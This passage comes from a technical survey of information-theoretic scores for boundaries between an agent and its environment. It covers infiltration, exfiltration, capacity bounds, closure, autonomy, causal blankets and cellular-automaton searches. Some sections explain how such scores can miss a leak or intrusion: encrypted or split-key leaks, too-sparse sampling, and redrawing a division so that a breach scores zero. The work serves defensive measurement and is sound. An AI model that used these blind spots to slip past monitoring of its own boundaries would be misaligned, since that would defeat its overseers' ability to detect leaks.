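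Empowerment doesn't bound exfiltration, because it covers only the permitted route through the actions and counts only effects the agent can sense. If a device reads someone's brain without their noticing, the leak adds nothing to their empowerment. To bound exfiltration, we need the capacity from the viscera to the next perceptions and environment, with the present actions, perceptions and environment held fixed. Suppose a program could vary a computer's power draw, and an outside meter misreads each variation one time in ten. The capacity is 0.53 bits per tick, even if the program has never used this channel and the exfiltration so far is 0.

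The original definition also assumes that the agent commits to all n actions in advance. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) traces how Capdepuy replaced this in 2011 with directed information from actions to observations, which allows the agent to react to what it observes. Being able to react also helps an intruder. Suppose a system displays a random bit, then copies a payload bit into its viscera if the environment repeats the displayed bit and leaves the viscera at 0 otherwise. An intruder who must fix the plan in advance guesses right half the time and can deliver at most 0.322 bits per attempt, whereas an intruder who watches the display can deliver 1 bit. C(s) allows the mixture to differ for each s, so it assumes an intruder who watches.

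The maximising strategy need not resemble what anyone will do. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) scores a person's influence by closed-loop capacity, and it uses the maximising behaviour only to score the person's situation, not to predict their actions. Similarly, the 60% attack rate that gives the 0.322 bits does not predict how often attackers will strike.

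*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's plasticity as the largest directed information from its observations to its actions over a chosen set of environments, and proves that for any agent and environment, the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment. Plasticity measures inward influence through the permitted route, which is how far the world can shape an agent through its senses. The inward capacity C(s) applies the same idea to the forbidden route.

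Abel and colleagues also prove that adding environments to the set never lowers an agent's plasticity. Capacity behaves the same way, so the problem of choosing φ recurs as a choice of which environment states to include. If the list includes every physically possible state, it will include one that melts the system, and every boundary will fail. The proposal to start from the world's mechanisms helps by limiting the list to states that something in the world can produce. An analyst who also knows how often those mechanisms can act may limit the mixture. If an attacker can strike at no more than one tick in a hundred, the capacity in the rare-attack example falls to 0.01 bits.

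Another of their results is that, over the same stretch of time, an agent's actual influence on its observations and their actual influence on its actions can't add up to more than a fixed limit, which depends on the number of possible observations and actions. Their example is a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end of the row, the lever does nothing and the light switches at random, so the mouse gets the most new information from the light. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse gets none. The limit applies only to actual influence, and the capacity for influence can be high in both directions. For example, on a radio channel where only one person can speak at a time, either person could fill the channel, but they can't both fill it at once.

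### Why some prefer actual influence

Janzing and colleagues considered capacity as a measure of causal strength and rejected it. They say mutual information measures factual influence, while capacity measures potential influence, which also reflects inputs that rarely or never occur. Their practical objection is that sparse data make the effects of rare inputs hard to estimate.

In the rare-attack example, a record of 10,000 ticks contains about ten attacks. If all ten forced the bit to 0, the estimated capacity is 0.322 bits, but if one failed and left the bit at 1, the estimate falls to 0.148 bits. The same failure changes the estimated infiltration by only about 0.0005 bits. If the record contains no attacks, an analyst can calculate the capacity only by assuming what an attack would do.

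A defender's estimate of inward capacity may be wrong because it relies on the defender's beliefs about the transition probabilities. *Active Inference* (2026) calls empowerment computed from an agent's beliefs subjective, and distinguishes it from objective empowerment, which uses the true probabilities. If the defender believes that an attack does nothing, the estimate is 0 even if the attack works.

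Actual influence better describes how a system normally behaves. But the usual input frequencies are a poor guide for defending against an attacker, who can choose a rare input on purpose. The sensitivity to rare inputs that drew the objection is then worth accepting, provided that someone tests those inputs directly instead of waiting for them to appear in a record.

### The average and the maximum over time

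Critch's aggregator can be a maximum over ticks, but this doesn't give a worst case as capacity does, because each tick's score is already an average over histories. If an attack may come at any tick with probability 0.001, every tick scores 0.001 bits, so the maximum over ticks is the same as the average over ticks.

The maximum helps when the danger is concentrated at known times. Over a life of 1,000 ticks, we can compare this attack with one that can come only at tick 500, with probability one half.

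| | Chance of at least one attack | Average over ticks | Maximum over ticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack possible at any tick | 63% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Attack possible only at tick 500 | 50% | 0.0003 | 0.311 |

The two systems are in similar danger, but their maxima differ by a factor of about 300. The maximum is useful for finding the tick at which a boundary is weakest, but it is a poor way to compare boundaries whose attackers act on different schedules. The capacity at tick 500 is 0.322 bits in both cases.

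### An encrypted leak

For the outward score, suppose the viscera hold a message bit M and a key bit K, which are independent fair coin tosses. A probe in the environment stores their exclusive or, M ⊕ K. Given only the present actions, perceptions and environment, the stored bit is a fair coin toss, but the viscera determine it completely, so the exfiltration is 1 bit. Outsiders have still learned nothing about the message, because M ⊕ K is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of M.

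If K later escapes too, outsiders can combine it with the stored bit and recover M. The later crossing also scores 1 bit, but this time it reveals the whole message.

| What outsiders already hold | What escapes | Exfiltration | Information gained about M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | M ⊕ K | 1 | 0 |
| M ⊕ K | K | 1 | 1 |
| K | M ⊕ K | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing | An unrelated coin toss | 1 | 0 |

The flow and the causal strength are also 1 bit in every row. All of these scores measure how much the viscera influence the environment, which is the same whether the escaping bit is a secret, half of a secret or noise. Measuring the loss of a secret requires specifying the secret and calculating its mutual information with what outsiders hold. If the key is weak, with K equal to 1 only one time in ten, M ⊕ K provides 0.53 bits about M, but the exfiltration is still 1 bit.

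Even a score for a named secret can mislead, because bits measure what an observer with unlimited computing power could work out. If someone encrypts a random million-bit message with a 128-bit key, the encrypted text carries at least 999,872 bits of information about the message, but in practice an observer without the key may be unable to read any of it.

### Information about a named message

Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2019), in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, draw the same distinction in neuroscience. "Information flow" sometimes means that one brain area influences another, whatever the content, and sometimes that information about a particular stimulus, which they call the message, travels from one area to another. They cite their own earlier finding that in some networks with feedback, the stronger Granger-causal influence runs in the opposite direction to the message.

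They model a system as nodes that send signals to each other at each tick, with memory as a signal that a node sends to itself. They require that information about the message M can't vanish from the whole system and later reappear. Simple definitions of information flow fail this requirement. Suppose several spies each carry one bit out of a building. If one spy has M ⊕ K, where K is a random key, and another has K, neither bit alone depends on M, yet M reappears when the spies meet. Checking each bit together with one other bit solves this case, but fails if the key is split between two spies, so that M can be recovered only when three of them meet. Checking each bit together with all the others fails if every spy has a double with the same bit, because no bit then adds anything to the rest.

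Venkatesh and colleagues therefore check every possible combination. A signal X carries information about M if there is some set Z of other signals at the same tick, possibly empty, for which

I(M ; X | Z) > 0

This yes-or-no test can require a lot of work. With 20 other signals, there are about a million sets to check.

For the encrypted leak, the answer is yes as soon as M ⊕ K leaves, because the viscera still hold K, and the two together reveal M. By this definition, the spy who has only K also carries information about M, although someone may have generated K without knowing the message. Venkatesh and colleagues acknowledge that this seems counterintuitive. The test is a good early warning because every piece that could later complete the secret triggers it, but it does not show whether outsiders can read anything yet. To test that, Z must contain only signals that outsiders hold.

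### Totals and relays

Directed information is the natural measure of total exfiltration when outsiders may keep records, because it counts a repeated leak only once. Suppose the viscera hold one secret bit that never changes. Over 100 ticks, a probe either reads the bit at every tick, or reads it at every second tick and is wiped in between.

| | Directed information | Exfiltration, summed | Flow or causal strength, summed |
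|---|---|---|---|
| Probe reads at every tick | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Probe reads, then loses the bit | 1 | 50 | 50 |

The secret is only one bit, and directed information gives 1 in both versions. It conditions on the environment's entire past, which assumes that outsiders never forget. This is a prudent assumption when outsiders may be trying to steal the secret. When the two sides take turns and react to each other, as in the auction example, directed information also leaves out what the inside merely copied from the outside.

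The same assumption is unwise for infiltration, because it hides an intruder who restores a guard's brain to an earlier state of mind. The sum of one-step infiltration is a safer measure of total inward influence.

Treating the environment as one party can hide the fact that information was stolen from a particular person. Suppose a bank gave a customer a one-bit password and still has it on file. A thief then obtains the bit, either with a device that reads the customer's brain or in a letter from the bank.

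| How the thief gets the password | Exfiltration, whole environment | Exfiltration, thief's records only | Flow or causal strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device reads the customer's brain | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bank sends it to the thief | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the analyst treats the whole environment as one block, the exfiltration is 0 in both rows, because the bank already had the password. If the analyst conditions only on the thief's records, the score is 1 in both rows, so the customer seems to have leaked the password even when the bank did. Only the flow and the causal strength give the right answer in both rows, because they hold the bank's file fixed while the customer's bit varies.

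A score should therefore discount relayed information when it is meant to show what the environment as a whole has gained, or whether the system produced the information itself. Intrinsic causal contribution suits the second purpose, and it is 0 in both rows of the table. A score should count relayed information in full when it is meant to show whether someone pierced the boundary, or whether a secret reached a person who did not have it.

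### Looking too rarely

In the world with fresh coin tosses, a sensor and no wire, looking at only every second tick gave an infiltration of 1 bit. Longer gaps have a stranger effect:

| Ticks between looks | Infiltration without the wire | Infiltration with the wire |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 or more | 0 | 0 |

With two or more ticks between looks, the score no longer distinguishes an intact boundary from a pierced one. At two or three ticks, the toss that was in the environment at one look has reached the interior or the action by the next. The analyst never saw it in the sensor, so ordinary perception looks like a breach. At four or more, that toss has already left the system, and the interior holds tosses that had not yet happened at the earlier look, so the score is 0 even with the wire in place.

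Intervention doesn't remove the error. If an experimenter sets the environment's bit by hand and looks two ticks later, the bit is in the viscera, so the flow and the capacity are also 1 bit. The same error occurs outward. If someone forms a thought and speaks it between two observations, the speech counts as mind-reading because the analyst never saw the thought in the person's actions.

The gap between observations has to be shorter than the shortest delay from the environment through the senses to the interior, and from the interior through the actions to the environment. An analyst who does not know these delays can compute the score at several gaps. In the table, shortening the gap from two ticks to one removes the false infiltration and leaves the true one. This test works only if the recording is sampled often enough to include the short gap.

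### Which measure for which purpose

Attribution is the only purpose for which neither direction yet has a good single score. To find out which part of the environment is responsible for a crossing, an analyst can cut the arrows from one part and leave the others in place. Causal strength suits this better than information flow because it weights situations by how often they occur, so it preserves the timing of a burglar who waits for an open door. The analyst also has to cut the arrows from groups of parts, since several may deliver the same bit.

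| Direction | Purpose | Measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inward | Detecting a breach | Flow, with some weight on every listed environment state | States that nobody listed |
| Inward | Bounding what could enter | Channel capacity at the system's worst state | How likely or harmful an attack is |
| Inward | Attributing a crossing to a source | Causal strength of that source's arrows | Redundant sources, unless one cuts them together |
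| Inward | Totalling what entered | Infiltration, summed over ticks | Anything that the system's present state already reflects |
| Outward | Detecting a leak | Flow if one can randomise the viscera, otherwise exfiltration | Whether outsiders can read what leaked |
| Outward | Bounding what could leave | Channel capacity from the viscera, with actions, perceptions and environment fixed | How much leaks in practice |
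| Outward | Attributing a leak | Causal strength for the route, intrinsic causal contribution for the origin | Theft of relayed secrets, if one looks only at the origin |
| Outward | Totalling what left | Directed information, or mutual information between a named secret and outsiders' records | Theft of anything that the environment once held, in the case of directed information |

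## Using the scores to find where a system ends

Every score so far is computed for a given boundary between inside and outside, but the same quantities can also help find that boundary. An observer tries many divisions of the world, scores each one, and keeps a division that little information crosses. This would help someone who finds an unfamiliar pattern in a simulation and does not know which parts belong to it.

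### Informational closure

Bertschinger, Olbrich, Ay and Jost proposed a criterion of this kind in 2006, which Chang, Biehl and colleagues (2019), in *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness*, restate. Let Z be the candidate system and R the rest of the world. The inflow is

I(Zₜ₊₁ ; Rₜ | Zₜ)

and the system is informationally closed when the inflow is zero. The 2006 paper's term for this quantity is information flow, but it uses only observed probabilities, unlike the interventional measure that Ay developed with Polani.

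The inflow is the same as Critch's infiltration, except that it does not condition on the perceptions. If Z is the inner block X, the inflow is therefore the sum of perception and infiltration.

In the world with fresh coin tosses, a sensor and no wire, the infiltration is 0 but the inflow is 1 bit per tick, because every toss that the sensor passes on gives the interior new information. Including the sensor in the system doesn't make the system closed, because the sensor then takes in the next toss. An agent that learns anything new from its senses is therefore not closed, even if its boundary is sound.

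A system that receives sensory input can still be closed if it can predict that input. Biehl and Kanai (2020), in *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter*, recall the 2006 paper's suggestion that this kind of closure might capture modelling in the abstract, regardless of a system's internal structure or whether it contains explicit representations.

### The trivial case

A search for the division with the least inflow would first turn up things that nobody was looking for. The whole world has no inflow, because nothing lies outside it. Neither does a cell that tosses its own coin at every tick and ignores its neighbours. Closure is trivial when the system and its surroundings are unrelated, so the 2006 paper adds the condition that the surroundings must carry information about the system's next state:

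I(Zₜ₊₁ ; Rₜ) > 0

The degree of non-trivial closure is this information minus the inflow:

I(Zₜ₊₁ ; Rₜ) − I(Zₜ₊₁ ; Rₜ | Zₜ)

Suppose a lamp alternates between on and off at every tick, and its starting state is unknown. A cell that runs its own two-step clock, in step with the lamp, has an inflow of 0, because its present state determines its next one. The lamp's state also gives 1 bit of information about the cell's next state, so the non-trivial closure is 1 bit. A cell that merely copies the lamp has the same scores. Chang and colleagues, following the 2006 paper, call the first case modelling and the second passive adaptation, and note that the inflow doesn't show what causes the system's next state. Ay and Polani's flow from lamp to cell distinguishes the two cases, since it is 0 for the clock and 1 bit for the copy.

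If the copying cell misreads the lamp one time in ten, its non-trivial closure falls to 0.32 bits, while a cell that models the lamp with its own clock still scores 1 bit. Chang and colleagues argue more generally that whenever the environment is more predictable than a system's observations, the system can achieve more closure by modelling the environment than by copying the observations.

The added condition also excludes some things that look like individuals. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule, a glider is a pattern of five live cells that returns to the same shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. If an observer follows a glider through empty space without knowing which of the four shapes it started in, each shape gives 2 bits of information about the next. The inflow is 0. But the surroundings are always empty, so they carry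 no information about the glider, and its non-trivial closure is 0, the same as for the cell that tosses coins. The glider could score higher only if its surroundings varied, so the result again depends on the world distribution.

### Autonomy

A measure that rewards a system for determining its own future would separate the glider from the coin-tosser. The same four researchers proposed one in *Autonomy* (2008). Their first version is the information that the system's present state gives about its next one, conditional on the history of the environment. With only the environment's present state in the condition, it is

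A = I(Zₜ₊₁ ; Zₜ | Rₜ)

They say that it works well when the system can't influence its environment and the two don't act synergistically. When the system controls its environment completely, they recommend dropping the condition:

A* = I(Zₜ₊₁ ; Zₜ)

The two versions differ in who gets the credit for a regularity that the system and its surroundings share. A gives it to the environment, and A* gives it to the system. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, derive the relation between them:

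A* + inflow = A + I(Zₜ₊₁ ; Rₜ)

The non-trivial closure is therefore A* − A. Here are the values for a system that consists of one fair bit:

| System | A* | A | Inflow | Non-trivial closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its bit, surroundings unrelated | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses its own coin at every tick | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs a clock in step with the lamp | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copies the lamp | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
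| Copies weather that persists nine times in ten | 0.53 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Copies a fresh coin toss | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flips its bit when a fresh coin shows heads | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

A is 0 for the clock although the clock runs without the lamp, and A* is 1 for the copy although the lamp alone determines the copy's state. *Autonomy* acknowledges this ambiguity and defines a causal version of the measure for when the interaction structure is known. Synergy remains a problem for the causal version, because neither side alone determines the outcome. In a later summary with the same title, Bertschinger (2009) reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory, which fits the first two rows of the table.

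The inflow can be positive even when the surroundings alone carry no information about the system's next state. In the last row, the coin alone reveals nothing about the next bit, but the inflow is 1 bit. Chang and colleagues write that the inflow must be 0 in such cases, which is true when the two processes are entirely independent but not in general.

### Growing a boundary one variable at a time

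Krakauer and colleagues want a procedure that could identify living individuals on another planet without knowing what form life takes there. They treat individuality as a matter of degree and allow individuals to contain other individuals, as a body contains cells. An ant colony or a virus can therefore score high or low, whereas a definition based on replication has to either include or exclude it.

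Their procedure starts with a small system and moves variables into it from the environment. Let D be the added variable and R′ what then remains outside. The inflow changes as follows:

new inflow = old inflow − I(Zₜ₊₁ ; Dₜ | Zₜ) + I(Dₜ₊₁ ; R′ₜ | Dₜ, Zₜ, Zₜ₊₁)

Adding a variable to a system makes some outside influence internal, but the variable also brings in outside influence of its own. If autonomy rises and the inflow falls, Krakauer and colleagues take this as evidence that the variable belonged to the individual. The boundary is in the right place when adding more variables no longer improves how well the system predicts its own future. For example, they expect that adding an animal's metabolism to a description of its motor system would improve the prediction, but that adding a second animal's limbs would not.

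The preprint does not test the procedure on data, and a small case shows a difficulty. In the sensor world without the wire, suppose we start from the viscera and add the other parts in turn:

| System | A* | Inflow |
|---|---|---|
| Viscera | 0 | 1 |
| Viscera, actions | 1 | 1 |
| Viscera, actions, perceptions | 2 | 1 |
| The whole world | 3 | 0 |

Autonomy rises at every step, so it gives no reason to stop before the system includes everything. Krakauer and colleagues prove that neither version of autonomy can ever fall when the system grows. Even adding a stone from the next field raises A*, because the stone's state predicts its own future. The inflow would not fall, so requiring autonomy to rise and inflow to fall keeps the stone out. But this requirement also keeps the actions out of the agent in the table, because adding them leaves the inflow at 1 bit. Critch's score does better here.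 Its conditions include the perceptions, so it is already 0 for the viscera and actions.

Krakauer and colleagues suggest that A* − A will be high for a community whose members interact synergistically with their surroundings. This conflicts with their own formula because, as they note earlier in the paper, synergy makes A larger than A*, which makes the difference negative (−1 in the coin-flipping case). A high value of A* − A indicates redundancy, in which the system and its surroundings hold the same information about what comes next.

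The analyst must also choose a scale, because a system may be closed in a coarse description and open in a fine one. Chang and colleagues give the example of neurons, whose individual spikes are noisy while their average firing rates are stable. Krakauer and colleagues argue that slow averages predict the future better than the fluctuating parts they summarise. Choosing the scale also creates a risk for a defender. If an outsider keeps rewriting one cell of the interior, a description that leaves out that cell can be closed, and the score won't reflect the intrusion.

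### Causal blankets

*Causal blankets* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) instead fixes only the division between an agent X and an environment Y, and derives the perceptions and actions from their recorded pasts. Two pasts of the environment count as the same if they lead to the same forecast of the agent's next state, whatever the agent's own past. The resulting groups are the values of the agent's sensory variable, which is the smallest summary of the environment's past that makes the rest of that past useless for predicting the agent. Grouping the agent's pasts in the same way, by their effect on the environment, gives the active variable. The two variables together are the causal blanket.

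In the sensor world without the wire, the next interior and action depend on the environment's past only through the sensor's current state. The procedure would therefore find the sensor without anyone labelling it. Rosas and colleagues prove that every division into two sides has exactly one causal blanket, apart from relabelling. Their proof does not require the system to be Markovian or in a steady state.

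They prefer this to the Markov blankets of active inference for two reasons. The usual Markov blanket condition is symmetric between inside and outside and applies to a single moment, so it gives the loop no direction. It also requires the blanket to contain, at that moment, everything the interior shares with the environment, so an agent couldn't remember an old event that it is neither sensing nor acting on now.

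Causal blankets are poor detectors of a breach because every division is guaranteed to have one. Rosas and colleagues define the sensory variable so that no information bypasses it, which makes the full-history transfer entropy beyond the blanket zero by construction. With the wire in place, the sensory variable has to include the environment's current coin toss, so the wire becomes one of the agent's senses. An engineer could still learn something by comparing the senses the procedure finds with those the designer intended.

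Searching for the division that minimises Critch's own score can hide the same breach. Reassigning the wired cell from the viscera to the perceptions lowers the infiltration from 1 bit to 0, although the wire is still there. Anyone using the score to detect breaches should therefore choose the division first and keep it fixed.

Like full-history transfer entropy, causal blankets can miss causal influence. In the world where the two sides copy each other perfectly, the procedure finds no senses or actions, although each side determines the other at every time step.

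To judge whether a division is a good one, Rosas and colleagues split the total dependence between the two sides into three parts:

I(Xₜ₊₁ ; Yₜ₊₁ | X≤ₜ, Y≤ₜ) + TE(A→Y) + TE(S→X)

The second and third terms are the transfer entropies that the blanket mediates, where A and S are the active and sensory variables. The first term is dependence between the two next states that neither past explains and the blanket cannot account for. It may come from real joint behaviour of the two sides, or only from sampling too rarely. They conclude that if this term is large, the pair is a poor candidate for a description in terms of perception and action. In the sensor world, this term is 0 and the total is 1 bit per tick, with or without the wire.

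### The grasshopper

Any method that assigns fixed variables to the inside of an agent has trouble because real agents move. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, raised this objection to using Markov blankets as boundaries, and Lakin wrote it up as an imagined conversation in *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*. Suppose a model's variables are the physical properties of small regions of space and time, and a grasshopper may hop left or right depending on what it meets. A fixed set of regions that covers both landing places includes some empty air, and a set that covers only the regions certain to contain the grasshopper leaves part of it out.

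A small example makes the effect on the inflow easy to calculate. Suppose a creature carries one fair bit that never changes and lives in a world of two cells. At each tick it stays where it is or jumps to the other cell, each with probability 1/2. An observer who takes the left cell as the system will sometimes see it empty, and can then tell from the right cell which bit might arrive.

| Candidate system | Inflow |
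|---|---|
| Left cell | 0.25 |
| Both cells | 0 |
| The creature's bit, wherever it is | 0 |

The left cell has a positive inflow although nothing enters the creature. The pair of cells is closed only because it is the whole world, including the empty cell. The third candidate is the one we want, but its location changes from tick to tick.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, accepted the objection only for a narrow definition in which a blanket must consist of nodes in a fixed network. The general definition is based on statistical independence, so it can use any variable computable from the state of the world, including "the bit that the creature carries". He admitted that variables that follow a moving thing are tricky and that he had no full answer. Lakin reported that three other alignment researchers disagreed with the objection. Demski later marked his own post on the subject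 as no longer endorsed, and Lakin removed the objection from the original article.

Wentworth's reply seems right as a matter of definition, and Critch's four parts already allow for it. But the reply makes the search harder, because an observer must now consider every function of the world's state as well as every set of cells. With so many functions, some will have a low inflow by accident or because they combine scattered, unrelated pieces.

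### Searches in cellular automata

*Autonomy* (2008) applied the idea to patterns that move. It evaluated its measures on simple automata, an agent moving in space, gliders in the Game of Life, and an automaton by Francisco Varela and colleagues in which a membrane forms and maintains itself. It concluded that the analysis raised questions about the distinction between system and environment, which the paper had taken for granted.

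More recent work on Lenia, the cellular automaton with smooth gliders, has used behavioural tests. *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (2024) used automated search to find patterns that pass tests of agency, such as surviving moving obstacles. Some of these agents collide without merging, and under certain conditions a collision between two of them produces a third. A fixed division into one inside and one outside could not describe this. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) tested how four Lenia creatures cope when parts of their world are hidden from them. A search of preprints since 2024 found no flow scores for gliders or Lenia patterns, but it could easily have missed some.

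The closest recent calculation, in Doubrovinski's *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026), uses a simpler automaton. It overwrites a region of the grid with every possible content and tests which later regions reveal what was written. Up to small constants, this amounts to Ay and Polani's flow with uniform inputs and fixed surroundings. A later region counts as a descendant of the first if it reveals what was written, is connected, is nearly as small as possible, and can be located by a short program. The short program makes it possible to follow a moving object without choosing its path by hand. The preprint states that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, formulated the definitions, proved the results, ran the computations and wrote the text under the author's direction, so the proofs should be checked independently.

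The worked example is the parity rule, under which a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of its four neighbours are 1. A square of side q moves off in four directions, and by step q the four regions can no longer affect one another. Doubrovinski counts them as four individuals. At later steps that are powers of two, each holds an exact copy of the original. Half of the eastern region and half of the western one, which together are the same size as one region, also reveal the original square, so a search that relied on information alone would accept this hybrid. Requiring regions to be connected rules it out.

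Doubrovinski's test for a boundary asks whether the cells just outside a region leak into its descendant. For a 4×4 square and the ring of cells around it, the descendant receives this many bits from the ring, out of a possible 16:

| Steps later | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring one cell wide | 2 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| Ring two cells wide | 8 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 12 | 16 | 0 |

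An observer who looked only at steps 8 and 16 would think the square had no leak. The leak is the same for every square of this size, regardless of its contents or position, because under the parity rule the effect of a change doesn't depend on the surrounding pattern. The test therefore gives no reason to draw the boundary around one square rather than another of the same size.

Doubrovinski expects the test to pick out particular regions only under a rule with membranes that repair themselves. A membrane made of ordinary cells opens when those cells are overwritten. If the rule makes the membrane permanent, the pattern of possible influences already shows where the boundary is, and measuring information adds nothing. Constructing a rule with self-repairing membranes and proving that the test selects exactly the regions they enclose is one of the preprint's open problems.
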